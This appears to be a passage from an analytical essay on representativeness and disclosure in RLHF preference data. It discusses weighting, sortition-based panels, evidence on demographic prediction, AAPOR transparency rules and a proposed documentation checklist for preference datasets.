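Weights make an estimate depend more heavily on fewer people. If the weights are unrelated to the answers within the sample, the variance increases by roughly a factor of

1 + CV²

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. PAIR's weights average 1, and the average of their squares is (2/3 × 0.75²) + (1/3 × 1.5²), or 1.125. The factor is therefore 1.125, and the nine labels on each tweet are worth eight equally weighted ones. The adjusted file contains 12, so any software that treats the copies as new labels will report a standard error that is too small.

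In the running example, the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 give a factor of 1.56. If 1,000 raters judged one pair each, the weighted estimate would be as precise as one from 640 equally weighted raters, and its standard error would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points. That increase is worth accepting to remove 4.5 points of bias. If people over 65 were 20% of users but only 2% of raters, the factor would be 2.65, and the 1,000 raters would give the precision of only 377.

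Small pools make this worse. If the developer has 50 raters who each supply 2,000 labels, only ten of the raters are over 50, and each of those ten accounts for 5% of the weighted estimate. One unusual rater could then change the estimate noticeably. Survey researchers often cap large weights for this reason, accepting some bias in return for lower variance.

### Panels chosen by lot

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows a method for selecting citizens' assemblies. The algorithm sets up a lottery over all panels of raters that meet demographic quotas. It raises the lowest selection probability of any rater as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on.

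They used the lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel is a single panel drawn from it, and training uses only the members' comparisons. The Soft Panel keeps everyone and weights each rater by π_i, the chance of being on a panel:

Soft Panel loss = Σ π_i L_i / Σ π_i

Here L_i is the average loss over rater i's comparisons, so raters who supplied many comparisons get no extra influence. In simple cases the weights are ordinary post-stratification weights. If a pool of 1,000 has 200 older members and a panel of 100 must be half older, each older rater has a 25% chance of selection and each younger one 6.25%. The ratio is four to one, the same as between their post-stratification weights of 2.5 and 0.625.

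Sana and colleagues applied both schemes to PRISM, with quotas for American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained Llama models with up to eight billion parameters and asked each one 3,000 questions based on a 75-clause "constitution" that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers. The table gives the results for the largest model, where the score is the average number of the four rivals that each version beat:

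| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel version beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of direct comparisons, and the Soft Panel version beat it in 52.0%. The smaller models ranked in the same order.

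Sana and colleagues attribute the Hard Panel's lead to representativeness. That is hard to accept for most of the lead, because they also prove that the Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. The two schemes are equally representative on average, so something else must explain most of the gap between 61.8% and 52.0%.

Repetition could explain the differences in scores. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the model saw each Hard Panel comparison about 20 times, each comparison from the American sample about 12 times and all the others twice. The scores follow the same order. When the researchers shortened training for the two small datasets, the ranking held and the gaps narrowed, but the model still saw each Hard Panel comparison about 12 times. Luck could also explain the differences, because the researchers drew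 only one panel and their confidence intervals don't account for variation between panels. None of the five versions used 145 raters picked without quotas, which would have been the natural control.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, because the researchers drew from the whole PRISM pool to get enough people for the quotas. The panel still beat a sample made up entirely of Americans on a test of American values.

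The Soft Panel's two-point advantage is the cleaner estimate of what weighting achieved, and it is small. It may not come from demographics alone, because the Soft Panel also gave equal influence to prolific and occasional raters from the same group, while the unweighted version did not. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the 2026 ICML version, adds a second preference dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". In that version, the Soft Panel was more competitive when selecting a panel meant discarding much of the better data.

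### Weighting in model evaluation and plural reward models

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the largest recent application of these methods, compares finished models instead of training one. In the study, 23,404 Prolific members in the United States and the United Kingdom talked to two anonymous models at once and chose between them. The researchers, who work for Prolific, fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and gives each of 28 models an overall score, with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then averaged the adjustments by population share, which makes this MRP for preference data. Because the adjustments are added together, the method needs only the separate population totals for each trait, but it would miss a preference particular to, say, young conservatives.

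Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

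Petrova and colleagues also average scores, which can give a different result from averaging people's preferences. Suppose 90% of younger users and 50% of older users prefer one model to another, there are no ties, and the groups are the same size. The overall share is 70%, but averaging the two groups' scores and converting the result back into a share gives 75%. A developer who wants the overall share should convert each group's score into a share before averaging.

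Other researchers want training to preserve disagreement. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each body of opinion influence in proportion to its share of the population. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a set of reward models so that the fraction of models that score one reply above another matches the fraction of raters who prefer it. This requires no information about who the raters are, but the models will reproduce any skew in the sample of raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds a jury of personalised reward models from PRISM. The jury's make-up and voting rule could each change the outcome substantially, especially when the jurors disagreed.

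### Too few labels to fill the groups

Machine learning researchers often object that three labels per item are too few to weight. If 20% of the raters are over 50 and three raters judge each pair, about half of the pairs (0.8³) will have no label from an older rater, and weighting can't correct for that within those pairs.

But the labels as a whole can match the population even if the labels on each item don't, because the weights apply to raters and training pools older raters' labels on many similar pairs. The objection is much stronger if a developer wants to know how people are split on one pair, or if older people's preferences depend on details that few of the pairs contain.

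The number of raters limits weighting more than the number of labels per item does. Two sexes, six age bands, five levels of education, four ethnic groups and four regions make 960 combinations, so PRISM's 1,394 raters would average fewer than 1.5 in each. Raking and MRP can handle empty combinations, but only by assuming that the missing people resemble others who share some of their traits. Sana and colleagues couldn't form a panel of more than 145 people that met quotas on seven traits.

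### Whether demographics predict labels

A more serious objection is that demographic traits predict little about how someone will label. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual raters' labels. For raters the models had not seen, adding demographic details barely improved on using the text alone. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined a set of sexism labels in which differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else.

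Some studies with more information about raters explain more of the variation in their ratings. In *iNews* (2025), people rated how strongly news posts affected them. The content explained 13.1% of the variance, and adding a long list of personal characteristics raised this to 28.6%. Knowing who gave each rating raised it to 31.7%, so the list captured most of the stable differences between people. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also reports that combinations of traits explain substantially more than single traits. But a long enough list of traits can identify individuals. A model may then learn one person's habits instead of a group's, which wouldn't help a developer predict the views of people outside the pool.

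All these studies measure how well traits predict individual answers, whereas weighting corrects an average. Its effect depends on how much the groups differ on average and how far their shares of the rater pool are from their shares of the population. In the running example, age explains only about 1.5% of the variance in raters' choices, but weighting by age still moves the estimate by 4.5 points and makes the assistant five times as likely to give the cautious reply. In the sexism data, the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. The average from a pool with too few Black raters would therefore be noticeably off, even though most of the variance lay between tweets.

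Developers should worry more about an unrecorded trait, such as trust in doctors, that affects both who takes part and what they prefer. Even the standard traits are often missing. Every dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed records gender and age, but only three record education and only two record politics.

Unlike a pollster, a developer can ask a random sample of its own users a few questions, such as how often they use the assistant or see a doctor, and ask the raters the same ones. The users' answers would provide population figures for traits much more closely related to the subject, although the users who reply would also be self-selected.

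### False profiles and people nobody reached

Weights magnify the effect of false profiles in groups with few raters. If a quarter of the raters who claim to be over 50 are younger, and choose the way younger raters do, the weighted estimate in the running example falls from 45.5% to 43.6%.

Weighting can't detect false profiles, which in surveys can be concentrated in small groups. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) describes an online study of Orthodox Christians in the United States in which more than a quarter of the people who identified as Macedonian Orthodox were recorded as Black or Hispanic, and the researchers did not believe their own data. Langer also reports that YouGov withdrew findings about rising church attendance among young British adults after discovering fraudulent respondents in the groups the survey emphasised.

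Weighting also cannot supply opinions for groups with no raters in the data. If 5% of users are over 80 and no rater is, the post-stratification formula divides by zero. The usual solution is to merge the over-eighties with people in their seventies, which assumes the two groups think alike. MRP would produce a separate estimate for the over-eighties, but it would come entirely from the model. How much this matters depends on the target population. More than 10% of Americans did not use the internet when Mercer and colleagues wrote, which is a problem for a poll of the public but not for a survey of chatbot users.

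### How much bias weighting leaves

Mercer and colleagues measured how much bias weighting removes by comparing results from more than 30,000 interviews in three opt-in panels with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government and academic surveys, such as how many people smoke or own a home. They tried raking, propensity weighting, matching (which keeps the respondents most similar to a target sample) and combinations of these.

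| Adjustment | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and political traits | 6.3 |
| Best method tested | 6.0 |

The best procedure removed about 30% of the error. The choice of traits mattered far more than the statistical method, and political traits helped most on political subjects. Adding them cut the average error on questions such as whether people had voted from 22.3 points to 10.6, but made estimates for some questions about personal finances slightly worse. With raking on both sets of traits, increasing the sample from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the actual error stayed at 6.3 points.

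Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) repeated the exercise with 28 benchmarks. Three weighted opt-in samples had an average error of 5.8 points, compared with 2.6 for three panels recruited by random selection. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. Pew had weighted all six samples on 12 variables, including religion, partisanship, volunteering and internet use, many more than any preference dataset records.

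The gap between opt-in and randomly recruited panels isn't always so wide. Vehovar and Čehovin (2026), in *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, compared over a thousand survey items in Slovenia with benchmarks and expressed each error as a percentage of the benchmark. The median error was 16% for an opt-in panel after weighting and 14% for a panel recruited by random selection. The corresponding figures in Pew's data were 29% and 12%. An opt-in panel can evidently do nearly as well as a random one in some countries, but neither Slovenian panel was very accurate.

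The figures are only a rough guide, because most of these benchmarks are facts about people's lives and nobody has a benchmark for which chatbot replies the public prefers. If weighting removed 30% of the developer's nine-point error, the estimate would rise from 41% to about 44%, and the assistant would give the cautious reply about 7% of the time.

*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making a sample representative assume the answers are accurate, but in commercial opt-in surveys they often are not. With preference data, correcting only the sample can increase the total error. Suppose the developer's instructions contain the worked example that favours the cautious reply, which had pushed the recorded share up to 56%. Weighting by age would then raise the share to 59%, further from the true 50%.

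## What published preference datasets leave unrecorded

Weighting by age moved the developer's estimate from 41% to 45.5%. The developer could do this only because it knew each rater's age. Suppose it now publishes its 100,000 labels, recording only the choice made in each. Another team that downloads them can calculate that 41% favour the cautious reply, with a margin of error of ±0.3 points by the usual formula. If each row also included a rater code, the team would see that 50 people supplied all the labels. With a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same rater, the margin would be ±4.3 points.

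If the file included the raters' ages, the team could repeat the weighting. If it also included a retest in which raters agreed with themselves 68% of the time, the team could correct for random slips, which would lower the weighted estimate from 45.5% to 42.5%. The remaining 7.5 points of error come from differences between raters and users of the same age, which no column in the file would show.

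### What pollsters have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the main professional body for American pollsters. Organisations that join its Transparency Initiative promise to publish basic facts about their methods. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) has twelve entries. Besides naming the sponsor, members must publish:

- the exact wording and presentation of the questions, the response options, the instructions, and any earlier material likely to influence the answers
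- the rule that defines the population, the list or panel that supplied the sample, and any quotas, eligibility rules and payments
- the dates, languages and mode of the interviews, and how many people completed them
- the variables used for weighting and the source of the population totals, or a statement that nobody weighted the data
- attention checks, exclusions, screening for bots and any imputed answers, or a statement that there were no quality checks
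- what AI did in collecting or processing the data, and how people checked its work

A pollster may report a margin of error for an opt-in survey only with a detailed account of the model behind it. Otherwise, the pollster has to say that the sample is not a probability sample and explain what that means for the results. Most preference data come from opt-in pools, so under the same rule the ±0.3 points above could not be reported as a margin of error.

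Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), pollsters have to supply other details only on request, within 30 days. These include how the panel recruits and loses members, how coders were trained, and enough records to calculate a response or participation rate.

Members must also say who is missing from their sampling frame and, if possible, how many people that is. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* gives the example of an address list that covers 97% of adults. If the missing 3% differed from everyone else by 20 points, the bias would be 0.6 points. For a crowdwork platform that reaches 3% of an assistant's users, the same difference would produce a bias of 19.4 points.

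A disclosure standard alone did not make pollsters follow it. In 2014, shortly before the initiative's formal launch, HuffPost checked 140 polls from 86 organisations against AAPOR's existing disclosure rules, giving credit for any mention of an item, however brief. Only 24% of the polls mentioned the sampling frame, 33% the sample design and 43% weighting or stratification. Three gave a response rate. AAPOR now reviews two public reports from each member every two years.

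### A checklist for preference data

Most of AAPOR's items carry over to preference data with little change:

| Item | What to publish | Error it helps a reader examine |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Whose preferences the data represent, for which uses and languages | Coverage |
| Frame | Platforms, vendors and countries, and the groups they miss | Coverage |
| Selection and screening | Quotas, entry tests and how many people failed them | Coverage, nonresponse |
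| Participation and dropout | Numbers invited, started and finished, labels per person, pay | Nonresponse, sampling |
| Full instrument | Instructions, worked examples, screenshots, response options, order of items | Measurement |
| Rater identifiers | A random code for the rater on every row | Sampling |
| Repeated items | Pairs that the same rater judged twice, with the delay and the positions of the replies | Measurement |
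| Processing rules | Each exclusion and its size, the treatment of ties, how answers were combined, a mark on every AI label | Processing |

Two of these items, rater codes and repeats, go further than AAPOR's list. A poll has less need of them because it usually asks each person a question once. But AAPOR has a separate rule for people who code text, such as news stories. The pollster must report the number of coders, whether anyone calculated their agreement, and the result. Preference projects often use the same people as coders and as respondents, so they need both sets of disclosures.

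Kunilovskaya and colleagues score a paper's documentation by dividing the number of details it reports by the number that apply to its task. A project with one annotator loses no points for omitting agreement between annotators, while a paper on a subjective task has to report five additional facts about the annotators' backgrounds. They audited language-technology papers and found that reporting has improved since 2018, but that papers still often omit training, pay, how disagreements were settled and the level of agreement, especially when people are evaluating a model's output.

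Deciding whether a paper reports a detail can be difficult. Two human readers had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.585, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The language model that did most of the extraction scored 0.606 against the readers' final agreed labels. A total score also doesn't show which details are missing. Pay and rater codes count equally toward the total, but only the codes let someone recalculate a margin of error.

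### Six sources compared

The table applies the checklist to two early projects, PRISM, and three sources from 2025 and 2026. Community Alignment is the set of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues at Meta released with their five-country survey. PluriHarms contains harm ratings, which are closely related to preference data.

| Source | Raters and selection | Linked or repeated answers | What outsiders can estimate | What they can't |
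|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors who passed screening tests | Comparisons unpublished | An upper limit on random slips, from the reported agreement | Clustering by rater, stability, effect of weighting |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers chosen mainly for the quality of their dialogues | Public file holds chosen and rejected texts, with no rater codes | Whether choices follow visible features such as length | Clustering by rater, stability, effect of weighting |
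| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 Prolific members, some in census-matched samples | Rater codes and a few accidental repeats | Clustering, dropout after the first survey, effect of weighting, some instability | Preferences of those who never joined |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 people hired through a labeling platform | Rater codes, and 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each | Clustering, effect of weighting, how people divide on shared prompts | Preferences of those who never joined |
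| PluriHarms (2026) | 100 American Prolific members | Every rater scored all 150 prompts once | Clustering, how people divide on each prompt | Stability on an identical prompt |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card (2026) | Workers engaged through data platforms | Preference data unpublished | None of the five kinds of error | All five |

The InstructGPT paper is informative about its raters and prints their instructions and rating screen, but readers have to rely on its summary figures. It reports that raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two raters would agree that often if all raters shared the same preferences and each accidentally reversed 16% of their choices. They would also agree that often if nobody made mistakes and raters' preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair of responses. Having raters judge the same items twice would distinguish these cases, since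 they would match their own earlier answers 73% of the time in the first case and always in the second. The published figure shows only that independent accidental reversals affected no more than about 16% of choices.

Coyne quotes Anthropic's explanation that, for HH-RLHF, it banned a small number of crowdworkers for very poor work but mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Workers therefore probably understood the question in different ways, but readers can't use the public file to compare one worker's choices with another's.

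PRISM offers a rare chance to study dropout. The sortition study used comparisons from 1,394 of PRISM's 1,500 participants. The other hundred or so had already answered the opening survey, so anyone can compare their ages, education and what they wanted from a language model with those of the people who stayed. The survey data don't cover Prolific members who saw the study and ignored it.

Zhang and colleagues report that the platform paid Community Alignment's raters $28–90 an hour, depending on country and education. The instructions told raters to follow their own opinions, whereas many projects give raters a rubric. The median rater held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, and the busiest held 249 conversations. If the work had been spread evenly and the correlation within raters were 0.1, the 233,319 comparisons would carry about as much information as 32,000 independent ones.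 The real figure is lower because workloads were uneven. Readers can use the rater codes to calculate the correlation instead of assuming 0.1.

None of the six datasets was designed to show a rater the same item twice and publish the result. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same person had judged similar items. They say that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or timing records needed to measure non-attitudes. To detect whether raters understand "helpful" differently, a dataset would also need to ask each rater several questions about the same quality and link that rater's answers.

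The last row, the only one about a current leading model, is the least informative. Google's documentation had similar gaps in 2023 and 2024. Chalkidis found no information on how much preference data Google collected for Gemini or whether it filtered the data. Google did report choosing prompts while "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases".

### Ignored, unpublished or never collected

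A missing detail doesn't show that a developer ignored the error. Anthropic's 2022 paper reports what share of the comparisons came from one group of workers in a typical week, so Anthropic must have known who did the work. The released file omits that information, which is needed to study clustering, but Anthropic's researchers may still have adjusted for clustering themselves.

Public training code can show whether a training run accounted for the clustering of comparisons by rater. If the loss adds up every comparison without regard to the rater, the run ignored clustering, even if the developer knew about it. For a closed model, outsiders usually have neither the code nor the data. If the system card doesn't mention repeated items, readers can't tell from it whether the team ever retested its raters.

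Some information can't be published later because nobody collected it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that datasets often include timestamps, less reliably include rater identifiers, and usually lack records of workload, breaks and what raters had seen before. They did not audit datasets to establish this. Rater identifiers are probably the easiest of these to recover, because a vendor has to know who did the work to pay them. A developer that wants to know how stable its raters' choices were last year would have to find the same people and ask them again, and by then some may have changed their minds.

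### Reasons for not publishing

Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold individual records. Even if a random code replaces a rater's name, it links everything that person wrote. Someone who mentions a rare illness in one prompt and a home town in another may be easy to identify, particularly if AI is used to search the text. AAPOR tells pollsters to consider what readily available AI tools can do before they release data. It expects its members to share datasets on request, with identifying variables removed, but lets them wait up to a year. Developers could share preference datasets under the same rule, leaving out free text or detailed demographics. Removing the rater codes too would be excessive if the file contained only the developer's own prompts and the raters' clicks.

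Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold details. Detailed instructions show what a company wants its assistant to become, and the prompts may contain information about customers' business. AAPOR's code requires pollsters to keep a client's findings confidential unless the client permits publication, but its public disclosure rules apply once results are public. By analogy, a company could keep its internal preference data private, but if it announced that 60% of people preferred its new model, it would have to disclose who those people were and what they were asked.

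The code also requires full disclosure to the client, even when nothing is made public. Most preference projects could do the same with existing technology. A developer's contract could require the vendor to supply rater codes, screening results and dropout counts. The developer could then at least investigate its own data.

If a developer publishes its quality checks, raters can learn the golden questions and prepare for them. The developer can avoid this by reporting what kind of checks it used and how many raters failed them, then releasing the questions after it has stopped using them.

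Cost is a weaker objection, because for most items on the checklist developers would only have to keep or write down information that already exists. The exception is repeating items to test consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a full set of these tests would be expensive, but argue that a small subset of repeats would still be informative. Nobody yet knows how much testing is needed to noticeably improve the data.

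Partial disclosure would help a lot. In the running example, the developer could report in one sentence that 50 raters supplied 2,000 labels each, that labels from the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, and that raters agreed with themselves 68% of the time. A second sentence could give the number of raters in each age group and their average choices. With these figures, a reader could reproduce every correction at the start of this section without seeing a prompt or any individual's answers. The reader would still have to trust the developer's arithmetic and could not look for problems the developer had not thought of.

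An outside reviewer with confidential access could do both. AAPOR offers a limited precedent. When it formally investigates a complaint, members must supply enough detail for a fellow researcher to evaluate the study.

### Are transparent pollsters more accurate?

If disclosure made polls more accurate, developers would have a selfish reason to try it. In *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024), the polling site 538 compared the accuracy of pollsters that, as of December 2023, belonged to the Transparency Initiative or shared data with the Roper Center, a polling archive, with that of other pollsters. In 2000 they were over 3.5 points more accurate than pollsters that did neither, and 2.3 points more accurate than the average pollster. By 2022 the advantage had shrunk to about 1.8 points but was still statistically significant.

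The initiative began in 2014, so joining it can't have improved anyone's polls in 2000. Firms with more skill or money may both poll better and find disclosure easier. Some of the less careful pollsters of 2000 may also have closed before they could join.

Such comparisons can be fragile, as an earlier dispute shows. In 2010 Nate Silver, who founded the site, gave a ratings bonus to pollsters that had backed the initiative by June 1 or belonged to another polling body. Monmouth University's *Are Nate Silver's Pollster Ratings "Done Right"* (2010) objected that the general invitation to join went out on June 7, so the early supporters were mostly people who had planned the initiative or attended a conference in May. The link between transparency and accuracy fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Silver's three-factor model explained only 3% of the variation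 in error.

Monmouth suspected that the bonus was really rewarding experience, since 70% of the "transparent" pollsters had released at least ten polls, compared with 19% of the others. Its own figures give this explanation only partial support:

| Pollsters | Average error score, transparent | Average error score, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 262 | −0.63 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| At least 10 polls | −0.32 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
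| Fewer than 10 polls | −1.38 | 0.83 | 2.21 |

Lower scores are better. The gap nearly disappears among experienced pollsters, as Monmouth expected. It grows among the rest, which experience can't explain, but only eight of those pollsters counted as transparent, and the overall result depends heavily on them.

More recent evidence has not resolved the matter. In its review of polling for the 2024 elections, AAPOR (2025) found that firms that released more polls tended to have smaller errors. It warned that such traits are correlated with choices of sample and weighting, and that it could not classify some firms' methods because they had disclosed too little. The same problem makes it hard to test whether disclosure helps, since the methods of secretive pollsters are the hardest to hold constant. A better test, which neither 538 nor Monmouth ran, would track each firm's errors before and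 after it joined and compare them with those of firms that had not yet joined.

Forecasters can use transparency to judge pollsters without knowing why it works. Silver Bulletin, Silver's current site, still considers whether a pollster belongs to organisations that promote disclosure when deciding how much weight to give it. AAPOR's 2024 guidance on election polls calls transparency the best single indicator of an organisation "trying to do high-quality research", but its *Transparency Initiative* page says that AAPOR does not judge the quality of the methods members disclose. Kathleen Weldon of the Roper Center likewise told The Journalist's Resource (2026) that being transparent doesn't make a particular poll great.

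It is unknown whether better-documented preference datasets are also more accurate, because there is no equivalent of an election result to show what users wanted. Researchers could create a benchmark by asking a random sample of users to judge pairs from many developers' datasets, then checking whether the labels in the better-documented datasets agreed more closely with the users' choices. The developers that publish least would have to share some of their pairs.
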